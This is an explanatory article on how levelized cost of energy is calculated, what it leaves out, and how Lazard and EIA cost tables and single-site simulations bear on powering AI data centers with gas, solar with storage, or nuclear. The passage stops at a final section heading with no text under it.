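# Levelized cost of energy in forecasts of power supply for AI data centers

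## How levelized cost is calculated and what it omits

A large AI data center can draw a gigawatt of electricity, day and night. To forecast how AI companies will power such sites, forecasters have to judge which source will supply them and at what cost. They usually start with the levelized cost of energy (LCOE), which is a plant's discounted lifetime cost divided by its discounted lifetime output, in dollars per megawatt-hour ($/MWh). LCOE lets them compare a gas plant, which is fairly cheap to build but burns fuel for decades, with a reactor or solar farm, where most of the cost is up front. A constant gigawatt adds up to 8.76 million MWh a year, so a difference of $10/MWh comes to about $88 million a year.

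### The formula

Juszczak (2024), in *Exceeding LCOE*, gives the full calculation, which follows the International Energy Agency (IEA):

LCOE = [ Σ (Iₜ + Mₜ + Fₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ ] ÷ [ Σ Eₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ ]

The sums run over every year t of the project's life. Iₜ is capital spending in that year, Mₜ is maintenance, Fₜ is fuel and other variable costs, and Eₜ is the electricity produced. The discount rate r is the cost of capital, the blended annual return that the project's lenders and owners require.

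IEEE's *Levelized cost of energy* describes LCOE as the constant price at which a project exactly breaks even in present-value terms. Each year's revenue is that price times the year's output, and future revenue needs discounting like any other money. Setting discounted revenue equal to discounted cost and solving for the price leaves the discount factor applied to output, even though electricity itself earns no interest.

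If the owner pays the whole capital cost at the start, and output, upkeep and fuel prices stay the same every year, the sums collapse into a short form:

LCOE = (capital cost × capital recovery factor + fixed upkeep) ÷ (8.76 × capacity factor) + variable upkeep + heat rate × fuel price

The capital recovery factor converts a lump sum into equal yearly payments. For a discount rate r and a life of n years, it equals r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1). The number 8.76 is the output in MWh of one kilowatt of capacity running for all 8,760 hours of a year.

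| Input | Unit | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cost | $/kW | Cost of building one kilowatt of capacity | 2,500 |
| Cost of capital | % per year | Return that lenders and owners require | 7.7 |
| Life | years | Period over which the plant repays its cost | 30 |
| Fixed upkeep | $/kW-year | Yearly costs that do not depend on output | 15 |
| Capacity factor | % | Actual yearly output as a share of output at full power all year | 90 or 40 |
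| Variable upkeep | $/MWh | Maintenance costs that rise with output | 3 |
| Heat rate | MMBtu/MWh | Fuel burned per MWh, in millions of British thermal units | 6.5 |
| Fuel price | $/MMBtu | Price of gas | 3.45 |

### A worked example

The example is a combined-cycle plant, which burns gas in one turbine and uses the exhaust heat to drive a steam turbine. Most of the inputs come from *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), a yearly cost survey by the investment bank Lazard. The capital cost is in the middle of the $2,400–2,600/kW range that Lazard reports from market quotes for plants due after 2028. The 7.7% cost of capital assumes 60% debt at 8%, 40% equity at 12%, and a 40% tax rate, which lowers the cost of debt because interest is deductible.

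At 7.7% over 30 years, the capital recovery factor is 0.0863, so the annual capital cost is about $216 per kilowatt, or $231 with fixed upkeep. At a 90% capacity factor, each kilowatt produces 7.88 MWh a year, so fixed costs are $29/MWh. Variable upkeep adds $3 and fuel adds $22, for a total of about $55/MWh. If the same plant runs at a 40% capacity factor, fixed costs rise to $66/MWh, variable upkeep and fuel stay the same, and the total rises to about $91/MWh.

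In *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) accounts for a federal rule that limits new combined-cycle plants without carbon capture to a 40% capacity factor. In its model, the limit raises their average LCOE from about $56 to $77/MWh.

The short form leaves out taxes and interest during construction. With the inputs from Lazard's cheapest combined-cycle case, it gives about $42/MWh, while the bank's full model, which solves for the price that earns the owners 12% after tax, gives $51. Nearly all of the difference is in the capital charge. The $55 above is therefore useful for showing how the inputs affect the result, but too low for a budget. Leaving out construction interest also understates costs more for projects that take longer to build. If spending is spread evenly over construction, interest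 at a 7.7% rate adds roughly 8% to the capital cost of a gas plant that takes two years to build and roughly 30% to that of a reactor that takes seven.

Fuel accounts for $22 of the example gas plant's $55/MWh, so doubling the gas price would raise its LCOE to about $77/MWh. Nuclear fuel costs only about $9/MWh on Lazard's assumptions, a small part of nuclear's LCOE, and solar has no fuel cost. Nuclear and solar are exposed mainly to the cost of capital, because capital accounts for roughly 85–90% of the LCOE in Lazard's low-cost cases for both. Raising the cost of capital from 4.2% to 10% increases the yearly payment on each dollar borrowed or invested for 30 years by nearly 80%. Over that range, Lazard's average LCOE rises from $130 to $291/MWh for nuclear and from $53 to $83/MWh for solar.

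The average for combined-cycle gas rises from $74 to $105, about the same dollar increase as solar's, but it includes plants that run only 30% of the time. The cost for the example plant, which runs 90% of the time, rises from $46 to $61. Cost forecasts therefore depend largely on gas prices for gas plants that run most of the time, and on financing terms for nuclear plants.

### When the power arrives

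The denominator of the formula gives every megawatt-hour equal weight, whether the plant produces it at noon or at midnight. The best-known objection to the metric is based on this equal weighting. Paul Joskow (2011) argued in *Comparing the Costs of Intermittent and Dispatchable Electricity Generating Technologies* that LCOE is a misleading way to compare variable plants, whose output follows the wind or sun, with dispatchable plants, which an operator can turn up and down.

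Utilities adopted LCOE when regulators set their prices and there was no wholesale market price for a new plant's output. They needed a simple rule for choosing among coal, gas and nuclear plants that would all run most of the time. Plants that generate during the same hours sell power of the same value, so the one with the lowest LCOE is also the most profitable. This may not be true when the comparison includes wind or solar plants, because they generate at different hours.

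The longer draft, Joskow (2010), shows this with two hypothetical plants. The market price is $90/MWh in 3,000 peak hours and $40/MWh in the other 5,760. The dispatchable plant costs $300,000 per megawatt a year plus $20/MWh to run, and has a 90% capacity factor. The variable plant costs $150,000 per megawatt a year and nothing to run, and has a 30% capacity factor. Their levelized costs are nearly identical, but which plant is more profitable depends on when the variable plant produces.

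| Plant | When it produces | LCOE ($/MWh) | Yearly revenue per MW | Yearly profit per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatchable | All peak hours, most off-peak hours | 58.1 | $465,360 | $7,680 |
| Variable | Off-peak only | 57.1 | $105,120 | −$44,880 |
| Variable | 500 MWh at peak, the rest off-peak | 57.1 | $130,120 | −$19,880 |
| Variable | Peak only | 57.1 | $236,520 | $86,520 |

The last row shows that the error can go in either direction. Joskow expected LCOE to undervalue solar relative to wind because the sun shines when demand is high. That expectation holds less well now. The example holds prices fixed, which is fair for one extra megawatt, but solar and wind have since grown enough in some markets to change which hours power is scarce. Lazard notes that heavy renewable output in Texas has shifted the system's peak into periods when renewables produce less.

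### Firmness

Firm power is power that is available whenever the load needs it, to a stated reliability. The Clean Air Task Force's *Beyond LCOE* (2025) distinguishes the cost of supplying a set amount of energy over a year from the cost of supplying a set amount every hour. Solar's LCOE measures only the annual cost. A solar farm that generates 8.76 million MWh a year matches the annual consumption of a gigawatt data center but does not provide firm power, because it generates nothing at night. Grimm, Oechsle and Zoettl (2024) similarly argue that falling renewable LCOEs do not show that electricity in Germany will get cheaper, because batteries or gas plants must fill the gaps in supply.

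Some gaps last much longer than a night. Juszczak describes 4–14 November 2024, when variable sources supplied less than 15% of Germany's electricity, compared with an average of 43% for the year. A battery that holds four hours of output can cover only a small part of such a gap.

Firming cost is the added cost of backing up a variable source so that it counts as firm. Lazard estimates it from the rules of regional grid operators, which credit each plant with the share of its capacity that the grid can count on in periods of greatest risk. Lazard prices the uncredited share at the operator's published cost of new firm capacity, then spreads the total over the plant's output. In PJM, the grid covering much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, solar gets credit for 12% of its capacity, firm capacity costs $5.50 per kilowatt a month, and solar's capacity factor is 18%. The firming cost is then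 (0.88 × 5.50 × 12) ÷ (8.76 × 0.18), or about $37/MWh.

This number needs care when applied to a data center because it is the price of meeting a region's reliability requirement with help from every other plant on the grid. Lazard warns that the total is not the cost of round-the-clock supply from one site. Conventional plants are not perfectly firm either. PJM credits combined-cycle plants with 78% of their capacity and nuclear plants with 95%, but Lazard adds no firming charge for them.

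### System costs and the starting date

System costs are the costs a plant causes beyond its own site, such as transmission, balancing and reserve capacity. LSE's *Beyond the levelised cost of electricity* puts them at up to $25–30/MWh in systems with a high share of renewables. Published LCOEs differ in which off-site costs they include. The EIA includes a transmission charge, while Lazard excludes network upgrades, substations and off-site gas pipelines. Lazard's combined-cycle figure therefore omits the cost of a pipeline, which can be a real expense for a gas-fired campus.

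LCOE also omits when a plant can start operating, so a plant that can start in 2028 may have the same LCOE as one that can start in 2035. The EIA compares all its technologies as if they entered service in 2031, the first year in which all of them feasibly could. Lazard assumes construction times of 12 to 18 months for large solar farms, 24 months for combined-cycle plants and 84 months for nuclear. Time to power, which runs from the decision to build until electricity reaches the data center, also includes time for permits, grid connections and equipment orders. Lazard reports that a shortage of gas turbines has stretched development well beyond historical norms. It writes that its analysis is "not a forecasting tool", and it makes no claim about how to supply the growth in data-center demand.

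### Proposed repairs

The EIA still uses LCOE but pairs it with the levelized avoided cost of electricity (LACE). LCOE is the revenue a plant requires, and LACE is the revenue available to it, which the agency estimates from what it would otherwise cost to supply the energy, capacity and reserves the plant provides. Dividing LACE by LCOE gives the value-cost ratio, and a plant with a ratio above one is attractive to build. LACE helps explain why the agency's model adds far more onshore wind than solar, even though their average LCOEs for 2031 are similar, since wind is worth more to the grid in certain regions.

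LACE addresses Joskow's complaint fairly directly, but it requires a model of the future grid, and its results depend on the scenario. The 40% limit on combined-cycle plants, for instance, raises their LACE as well as their LCOE, partly because the same yearly capacity payment is spread over fewer megawatt-hours. The EIA adds that actual decisions to build also depend on policy and other non-economic factors.

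The IEA instead adjusts LCOE for the value of a plant's energy, capacity and flexibility. In its projections for the United States in 2050, which Juszczak tabulates, the adjustment raises solar from $25 to $60/MWh and leaves nuclear at $100. The adjustment assumes an average system. *SLCOE*, a later paper on the same problem, argues that it therefore cannot reflect how quickly a technology expands or how the rest of the system is laid out.

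*System LCOE* (Ueckerdt, Hirth and colleagues, 2013) proposes a measure, also called system LCOE, that adds the costs that LCOE omits to the plant that causes them. It is the generation cost plus the integration cost of one more megawatt-hour. The paper finds the integration cost by comparing the rest of the power system with and without the variable source. Suppose the other plants deliver power at €70/MWh without wind, and at €75/MWh when wind replaces part of their output. The integration cost of wind is the extra €5 on each megawatt-hour they still generate.

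Integration costs have three parts. Balancing costs come from forecast errors, and grid costs come from new lines and congestion. Profile costs arise because other plants are still needed on calm days but sell less power, and because, as wind's share grows, turbines produce more power in windy hours than can be used. Ueckerdt and colleagues found profile costs to be the largest. In their model, which uses German load and weather data, integration costs start slightly below zero at very low wind shares and reach about €60/MWh at a 40% share, as much as the cost of generating the wind power. They left storage and long-distance transmission out of the profile-cost estimate and describe it as an upper limit. Integration costs also depend on how much time the other plants have had to adapt, so forecasters can't apply one system LCOE for wind to every grid.

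Robert Idel, in *Levelized Full System Costs of Electricity*, removes that dependence by calculating a full-system LCOE, the cost of serving an entire market with one source plus storage. This yields one number per technology and market, but it describes a power system that nobody intends to build. Idel therefore also calculates a version in which the source covers only 95% of demand. Juszczak reports that even at 95%, a mix of solar and wind costs up to $224/MWh.

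### One constant load instead of a grid

These corrections to levelized cost all apply to a grid or a whole market. Each omission matters either more or less for a single data center with flat demand than it does for them.

The timing of generation hardly matters when comparing plants that can run around the clock. A gas plant and a reactor that both serve a flat load generate power during the same hours, and utilities first used LCOE to compare plants like these. The two still differ in start date and fuel risk, but the cost comparison is sound.

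The timing of generation still matters for wind and solar. At Joskow's prices, suppose a constant one-megawatt load uses one megawatt of either dispatchable or variable capacity and buys power from the market when the plant isn't generating. Although the plants' LCOEs are within $1/MWh of each other, the load pays an average of about $56/MWh with the dispatchable plant, $62 with the variable plant that runs off-peak, and $47 with the variable plant that runs at peak.

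Many developers are considering behind-the-meter power, meaning generation on the customer's side of the grid meter or with no grid connection at all. A site without a connection can't buy power from the market when its own generation falls short, so the timing of that generation affects whether its supply is firm. The site avoids most of the cost of long-distance transmission and regional balancing, but it loses the grid's main service, which is backup from hundreds of other plants when one fails.

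That backup then has to be on site. The short formula can account for it with gas, because overbuild (capacity beyond the load, to maintain supply through outages or poor weather) acts as a lower capacity factor. If the owner of the example plant installs 50% more capacity than the data center draws, the capacity factor falls to 67% and the cost rises from $55 to about $65/MWh. Solar with storage has no such shortcut. The number of panels and batteries depends on the worst run of weather at the site, so analysts have to simulate the system hour by hour.

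For a data center without a grid connection, the plant's starting date gains more importance than any other factor. While waiting for a new plant, a grid operator can run its existing ones harder, and Lazard reports that this is already happening as demand grows. An off-grid data center has no older plants to use in the meantime, and its computers produce no revenue until the power arrives.

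## Published cost tables for gas, solar with storage, and nuclear

Most forecasters take their LCOE figures from one of two annual US tables, Lazard's and the EIA's. In the 2026 editions, Lazard puts the average cost of nuclear power at 2.4 times that of combined-cycle gas, while the EIA estimates that it is only 13% higher.

Lazard prices plants at current costs. For each technology, it models a cheap project and an expensive one and publishes the two unsubsidized results as a range. The EIA models plants that enter service in 2031, under the laws in force in December 2025. Most of its cost inputs start from a 2024 study by the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy, according to the EIA's *Assumptions to the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). The agency updates these inputs, adjusts them for 25 US regions, and subtracts any tax credits that a plant opening in 2031 could claim.

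| $/MWh | Lazard range | Lazard average | EIA average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar alone | 40–98 | 69 | 58 |
| Solar with a 4-hour battery | 61–156 | 109 | 94 |
| Combined-cycle gas | 51–129 | 90 | 77 |
| Nuclear | 175–255 | 215 | 88 |

### Gas

Lazard's gas range is wide mainly because its two model plants run for very different numbers of hours. The cheaper plant costs $1,450/kW to build and runs at a 90% capacity factor, and the more expensive one costs $2,100/kW and runs at 30%. If the more expensive plant also ran at 90%, its LCOE would fall from $129 to about $62/MWh. For a data center with steady demand, the relevant part of the range is roughly $51–62/MWh.

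Those capital costs are out of date for new orders. Lazard also gives an illustrative cost of $107/MWh for plants at recently quoted prices of $2,400–2,600/kW. This seems to be a midpoint between the costs of plants that run most of the time and plants that rarely run. Scaling up the capital charges in Lazard's two cases gives about $67/MWh for a $2,400/kW plant at a 90% capacity factor and about $152/MWh for a $2,600/kW plant at 30%. A forecaster who used $107/MWh for a plant that runs around the clock would overstate its cost by more than half.

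The EIA's $77 is high because it reflects a 40% capacity-factor limit on plants without carbon capture. Without that limit, it falls to $56. If the unrestricted plant runs 87% of the time, as the EIA assumed a year earlier, the two figures imply fixed costs of about $142/kW a year. These come to $41/MWh at a 40% capacity factor and $19/MWh at 87%. Fuel and variable upkeep add about $37/MWh in both cases.

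On September 14, 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency, or EPA (2026), repealed most of the 2024 power plant standards, including the rule requiring carbon capture at new gas plants that run most of the time. CBS News' *EPA to eliminate limits on climate pollution from power plants* (2026) reported that the repeal would probably face immediate legal challenges. Unless a court restores the rule, $56 is the better of the EIA's two figures for a data center.

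The EIA's estimate is close to Lazard's low end of $51, partly by coincidence. The EIA assumes a much cheaper plant, at $1,032–1,086/kW, but more expensive fuel. Its figures imply an average gas price of just over $5/MMBtu over the plant's life, compared with Lazard's $3.45. It also adds three percentage points to the cost of capital for new combined-cycle plants, because future climate policy could shorten their working lives.

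The EIA had already raised its combined-cycle capital costs by about 20% to reflect shortages of turbines, materials and labor, but its figures are still less than half of those Lazard reports from recent quotes. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2025) cautions that when turbine prices are high, older estimates tend to be lower than new ones for a specific project. Using $2,500/kW in the EIA's calculation would add roughly $20/MWh for a plant that runs 87% of the time, bringing the total back to about $76/MWh, almost the same as the published average that included the repealed rule.

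### Nuclear

Lazard takes its nuclear costs from the last two reactors completed in the United States, units 3 and 4 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia. It bases the high end of its range on $17,570/kW for unit 3 and the low end on $12,300/kW for unit 4, which industry experts suggested had cost about 30% less. The EIA instead uses an engineering estimate of $8,255/kW for a large light-water reactor, the standard type. That estimate excludes interest during construction, which the agency adds later in the calculation.

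Capital cost accounts for most of the gap between the EIA's $88 and Lazard's low end of $175. Replacing Lazard's $12,300 with the EIA's $8,255 would lower Lazard's low estimate by about $48/MWh. The EIA also subtracts a federal production tax credit, which pays about $33 for each megawatt-hour generated for ten years, or roughly $20 averaged over 30 years. Together, the two adjustments would lower Lazard's figure to about $107.

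Much of the remaining $19 probably comes from how the two sources treat inflation. Their costs of capital are close, at 7.7% for Lazard and 7.27% for the EIA. Lazard's sample model keeps the price of electricity the same in cash terms for 30 years, while upkeep costs rise by 2.25% a year. The EIA reports its results in constant 2025 dollars, which implies a price that rises with inflation. Such a price can start lower and still repay the same investment. At a 7.7% return and 2.25% inflation, the capital charge starts about a fifth lower. This difference affects every capital-heavy plant, so taking the solar cost from one table and the nuclear cost from the other would distort the comparison.

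Which capital cost is more realistic depends on whether Vogtle was typical. The EIA's estimate of $8,255/kW includes an extra 5% because developers tend to underestimate the cost of unproven designs. Even the cheaper Vogtle unit, at $12,300/kW, cost 49% more than that. Vogtle is only one project, and the drop in cost between its two units suggests that builders were learning. But the EIA assumes that reactor costs initially fall by only 5% each time total capacity doubles, and at that rate it would take about eight doublings to get from Vogtle's cost to the EIA's estimate. The estimate is therefore realistic only if Vogtle was unusually expensive or the industry learns much faster than the EIA assumes. For a data center planning to buy power from one of the next few large reactors, Lazard's range is the safer starting point.

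Lazard also gives an illustrative cost for restarting a closed nuclear reactor of $71/MWh over 20 years, or $39/MWh with the production tax credit. The cost is this low because the reactor, site and grid connection already exist. The estimate covers the three US plants with announced restarts: Crane in Pennsylvania, Duane Arnold in Iowa and Palisades in Michigan. Without the credit, a restart costs about as much per MWh as a new gas plant at quoted prices, but few closed reactors are in a condition to run again.

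Lazard estimates that power from small modular reactors, which developers hope to assemble largely from factory-made parts, costs $214/MWh, or $180 with the credit. Its average for large reactors is almost the same, at $215. Lazard based the small-reactor estimate on the average disclosed costs of three projects, Clinch River, Darlington and Natrium, and calls it "highly illustrative" because none will operate before 2030. The EIA puts the capital cost of small reactors at $9,831/kW, higher than that of large ones. Neither source yet provides evidence that the first small reactors will be cheaper per megawatt-hour.

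### Solar with storage

Both tables assume a battery that can run at full power for four hours but is small compared with the solar farm. Lazard pairs 100 MW of solar panels with a 50 MW battery that holds 200 MWh, and the EIA pairs 150 MW of panels with a battery of the same size. The EIA assumes a higher battery cost, about $380/kWh compared with Lazard's $270–365/kWh.

Neither plant could supply a constant load through an ordinary night. At a 25% capacity factor, Lazard's 100 MW of panels average 25 MW. On a day with ten hours of good sun, the battery would have to supply 350 MWh over the other fourteen hours to maintain that output, but it holds only 200 MWh. The EIA's *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2026) lists solar-battery plants, along with wind and hydropower, as "resource-constrained" to discourage comparison with plants that have a steady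 fuel supply.

Lazard's firming analysis tries to make the costs of solar and gas more comparable. It starts with the average of the low and high solar costs and adjusts it for the region's own capacity factor. In PJM, where the capacity factor is 18%, this raises the cost of solar from $69 to $86/MWh. Adding the $37 firming cost calculated earlier brings the total to $123. With the four-hour battery, the share of capacity that PJM counts as firm rises from 12% to 30%, and the firming cost falls to $29. However, the battery also raises the cost before firming to $138, so the total increases to $167.

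| Region | Solar | Firming | Total | Solar with a 4-hour battery | Firming | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 59 | 33 | 92 | 93 | 22 | 115 |
| Central Plains (SPP) | 84 | 26 | 110 | 134 | 19 | 153 |
| Midwest and Gulf (MISO) | 86 | 30 | 115 | 136 | 22 | 158 |
| New York | 83 | 37 | 120 | 132 | 23 | 155 |
| Mid-Atlantic and Midwest (PJM) | 86 | 37 | 123 | 138 | 29 | 167 |
| Texas | 73 | 62 | 135 | 115 | 35 | 150 |

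*Unsubsidized costs in $/MWh, from Lazard. Some totals differ from their parts by $1 because of rounding.*

The battery raises the total in all six regions. On these assumptions, backing up a solar farm with the region's other firm plants costs less than adding storage, but a data center without a grid connection can't draw on those plants.

The high firming cost for Texas comes partly from how its grid operator defines the capacity price. Lazard uses a firm capacity price of $11.67/kW a month in Texas and $5.50 in PJM. PJM subtracts what a new plant would earn by selling energy, while the Texas operator does not.

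Lazard's conclusion that renewables with firming costs included are still broadly competitive with combined-cycle gas depends on using the full range of gas costs, $51–129. The upper part of that range is for plants that run 30% of the time. A gas plant that runs 90% of the time costs $51–62, or about $67 at quoted prices. The cheapest firmed solar, in California, costs $92, or $83 with tax credits.

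Lazard adds no firming cost to gas, but this has little effect on the comparison. At PJM's 78% credit for combined-cycle plants, the same formula would add only about $2/MWh for a plant that runs 90% of the time. The larger limitation for data centers is that all these totals assume backup from a regional grid, which an isolated site doesn't have.

### How the tables perform as forecasts

Lazard says its survey isn't meant for forecasting, and the EIA warns that "direct comparisons of LCOE or LCOS across technologies are misleading" as a way to judge competitiveness. (LCOS is the levelized cost of storage.) In a press release that RealEstateRama reposted as *EIA releases the Annual Energy Outlook 2026*, EIA administrator Tristan Abbey calls the whole outlook "not a set of predictions". People use the tables to forecast anyway, so it is worth checking how well one year's edition predicts the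 next.

Scientific American's *Wind and Solar Energy Are Cheaper Than Electricity from Fossil-Fuel Plants* gives Lazard's 2025 ranges for gas and solar, and pv magazine gives the range for nuclear. The EIA's earlier averages, for plants entering service in 2030, come from its *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2025* (2025).

| $/MWh | Lazard 2025 | Lazard 2026 | EIA 2025 | EIA 2026 |
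|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined-cycle gas | 48–109 | 51–129 | 65 | 77 |
| Solar alone | 38–78 | 40–98 | 32 | 58 |
| Nuclear | 141–220 | 175–255 | 81 | 88 |

The low ends of Lazard's gas and solar ranges rose by 5–6%, while the high ends rose by 18% for gas and 26% for solar. Lazard attributes the increases to higher capital costs, persistently high interest rates, tariffs and supply-chain prices, and suggests that some developers managed these pressures better than others. Utility Dive (2026) reports that the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expects gas turbines to reach $600/kW by the end of 2027, nearly three times their 2019 price.

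Fuel prices, which Utility Dive also mentions, can't explain the change for new gas plants because Lazard keeps the gas price at $3.45/MMBtu to make its editions comparable. They do affect Lazard's estimate for existing gas plants, whose running costs rose from $24–39/MWh to $32–51/MWh. The nuclear estimate rose by about $35/MWh at both ends of the range. Nobody completed a new US reactor between the two editions, so the increase must come from revised assumptions about existing plants or their financing.

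Tariffs hit batteries harder. They cut off much of the supply of cheap Chinese cells, and Lazard's cost estimate for a stand-alone four-hour battery rose in a year from $115–254/MWh to $210–292/MWh.

The EIA's ranking changed even more than Lazard's. In 2025, solar with a four-hour battery was the cheapest of the three main options for data centers, at $53/MWh, ahead of gas at $65 and nuclear at $81. In 2026 it was the most expensive, at $94, partly because the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 ended tax credits for wind and solar earlier than planned. The EIA now assumes that solar-battery plants lose the production credit in 2028 and keep only a small credit for the battery. By the same rough arithmetic as for nuclear, the lost credit accounts for about half of the $41 increase. The EIA also raised its general cost of capital from 6.65% to 7.27%. It adds another three points for solar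 and storage projects while credits remain available, because new limits on Chinese components make it uncertain which projects will qualify.

The EIA's figures for gas and nuclear changed much less, by $13 and $6 respectively. But Synapse Energy's *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* notes that the agency's projections are very sensitive to gas prices and technology costs, because gas competes closely with wind and solar. In 2025, the EIA projected more new solar than onshore wind, even though solar's average LCOE was higher. In the 2026 edition, it projected more new onshore wind than solar.

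Extrapolating from earlier editions is also risky. Lazard's average for solar fell from $359/MWh in 2009 to $36 in 2021, then nearly doubled to $69 by 2026. Its average for gas rose from $60 to $90 from 2021 to 2026. Recent quotes are probably a better guide to the next edition than past averages. Lazard says its data may not yet include projects at the new gas prices. It expects further increases as those projects enter the data, perhaps followed by some return to normal.

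## Simulations of a power plant serving one data center

Unlike Lazard's firming analysis, some newer studies model a power plant built for a single site. In the most complete version, researchers set the site's demand for every hour and the share of hours in which the plant must meet it. They then simulate each supply option over a year of weather and equipment outages and look for the cheapest design that meets this requirement. Because the calculation counts only the energy the site uses, the result is an LCOE for firm power.

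*Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) applies this method across the continental United States. The simulated load is a fleet of Nvidia H100 GPUs training AI models, plus cooling that varies with the local weather. In each hour, solar panels serve the load first, and any surplus charges the batteries. When the panels fall short, the batteries discharge. A design passes if it meets the whole load in at least 99% of hours, which allows shortfalls in about 88 hours a year. Surplus power that the batteries can't hold isn't counted in the LCOE's denominator, so panels that the site needs only in winter raise the LCOE.

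### Sizing solar and batteries for one gigawatt

A constant 1 GW load uses 24 GWh a day. At a 25% capacity factor, each gigawatt of panels produces an average of 6 GWh a day, so the site needs at least 4 GW of panels. If the panels cover the load directly for eight hours, batteries have to supply the other sixteen, which takes 16 GWh of storage. Losses raise both the panel and storage requirements. With batteries that return 90% of the energy put into them, the panels have to produce nearly 26 GWh a day, which takes 4.3 GW.

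This design balances supply and demand only on an average day. If the panels produce 40% less than average on a typical December day, the site needs about 7 GW of them, and much of their summer output goes to waste.

Supplying power through runs of cloudy days is even more expensive. Covering one full day without sun takes another 24 GWh of batteries, which cost about $5 billion at $210/kWh. Repaying that over 20 years at a 7.7% cost of capital adds about $57 to every megawatt-hour the site uses, even if the extra batteries discharge fully only a few times a year.

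Gas engines can supply power on cloudy days for much less than batteries. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) puts their installed cost at $1,700–2,000/kW. On the same financing terms, a gigawatt of engines adds about $21/MWh, plus fuel for the hours they run. They can also run through a second and third cloudy day at no extra capital cost, so a small share of gas replaces the most expensive batteries.

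A supplement to an earlier version of Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues' hourly simulation, *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, shows how much equipment a site needs without gas. To meet a 99% target in eastern Colorado, the model's design has 399 MW of panels and about 1,190 MWh of batteries for a data center with a 57 MW design load. The design load is a peak with a safety margin, and the average draw is at least 18% lower. Scaled to an average draw of 1 GW, the design has at least 8.5 GW of panels and 25 GWh of batteries, compared with 4 GW and 16 GWh in the simple calculation.

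Newkirk and colleagues found that cost tracks the sunlight in a site's worst five-day stretch far more closely than its annual total. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California receive about the same sunlight over a year, but solar with batteries costs $210/MWh at the first and $610/MWh at the second. Their model uses a typical weather year, which smooths out some of the worst spells. When they repeated the sizing with actual weather from 2010 to 2023, the median cost rose by about $12/MWh.

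Seasonal gaps are even harder for batteries to cover, because the batteries would have to store summer power for months. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* (2025) proposes adding hydrogen storage to cover these gaps.

### Spare capacity for gas

Gas plants don't depend on the weather, but they break down and need maintenance. Pandey and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis describe a 200 MW data center with twenty-six 11 MW engines, totaling 286 MW. Normally 23 engines run at about 80% of full power, and the other three can be under maintenance or on cold standby. If a running engine fails, the other 22 increase their output slightly. Building 43% more capacity than the data center needs adds about $9/MWh in capital cost at the engine prices above.

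Larger machines need more spare capacity because each failure removes a larger share of supply. Vendors often recommend enough units to carry the load, plus one to cover a failure and one to allow for maintenance. For a 200 MW load, that rule gives:

| Unit size (MW) | Units to carry the load | Units with two spares | Total capacity (MW) | Overbuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 19 | 21 | 231 | 16% |
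| 30 | 7 | 9 | 270 | 35% |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | 400 | 100% |
| 200 | 1 | 3 | 600 | 200% |

The engine fleet in the SemiAnalysis example is larger than the rule requires, partly because running engines below full power reduces maintenance. The nine-turbine fleet, also a SemiAnalysis example, might need ten or eleven turbines in a hot climate because heat lowers their output. Large turbines require proportionally less extra capacity at larger sites. A 1 GW data center could follow the same rule with seven 200 MW units, an overbuild of 40%.

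Newkirk and colleagues estimate the energy a gas plant will fail to deliver because of breakdowns as:

Expected shortfall = 8,760 × Σ P(k) × max(0, load − k × unit size)

P(k) is the probability that exactly k units are working, and the sum runs over every possible k. If each unit is broken down 2% of the time, a single 200 MW turbine falls short by about 35,000 MWh a year, while twenty-one 11 MW engines fall short by about 220 MWh. The formula assumes that units fail independently, so it leaves out events that would stop them all at once, such as a pipeline failure. Every gas plant in the model also has enough diesel generators to carry the full load, with at least 72 hours of fuel.

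The US grid averages 99.93% uptime, and an isolated site has to pay for spare capacity to match it. Some developers accept less reliability. According to Pandey and colleagues, xAI and Crusoe could avoid overbuilding for their training clusters because large groups of GPUs are unreliable anyway.

A complete power supply can cost far more than the generator alone. *Beyond the Grid* (Curcio, 2026) compared nine on-site technologies with grid power and found that none was cheaper. Combined-cycle gas generated electricity at $47/MWh, but complete site energy, including standby charges for backup service, cost about $114/MWh.

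### Solar with some gas

The case for off-grid solar became prominent in December 2024, when Kyle Baranko, Duncan Campbell, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues published *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough*. They modeled thousands of combinations of solar panels, batteries and backup gas generators for data centers that could tolerate some interruptions. Heatmap, an energy news site, reported a cost of about $109/MWh for a system that gets 90% of its power from solar and batteries. The team's article in North American Clean Energy, *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, puts this at $23/MWh more than gas alone, which implies about $86/MWh for gas. A system with 44% solar cost nearly the same as gas, so most of the premium comes from raising the solar share from 44% to 90%.

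The authors had an interest in the result. Campbell works for Scale Microgrids, which builds and operates on-site power systems, and Baranko works for Paces, which helps developers find sites for them. Hausfather and Nan Ransohoff work on climate at Stripe, a payments company that buys carbon removal. In *Beyond the Grid*, a Paces podcast episode about the study, Ransohoff says the project began with a worry that new gas plants for AI would leave more carbon to remove. Campbell says he doubted at first that microgrids made sense for this purpose, even though he sells them.

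Campbell also says the study's main weakness is its assumption that the data center only trains models. Campbell had found almost no developers willing to build for training alone, because they want sites that can also serve users. Serving users requires higher uptime and, as James McWalter of Paces notes in the same conversation, leads developers to seek land closer to cities than the West Texas sites the study favored.

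*AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) adopts the same mix of 90% solar and 10% gas but offers no new simulation. Its example is a 500 MW site whose panels cover 19.7 square miles. At the 4.17 acres per megawatt that Newkirk and colleagues assume, that is about 3 GW of panels, or six times the load. Reinhardt estimates that such a site would cost $25–30 billion to build and equip, apparently including the data center itself. The paper describes the approach as unproven at scale. Reinhardt's company, XFR, works on analytics for off-grid installations.

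### Gas and solar in West Texas

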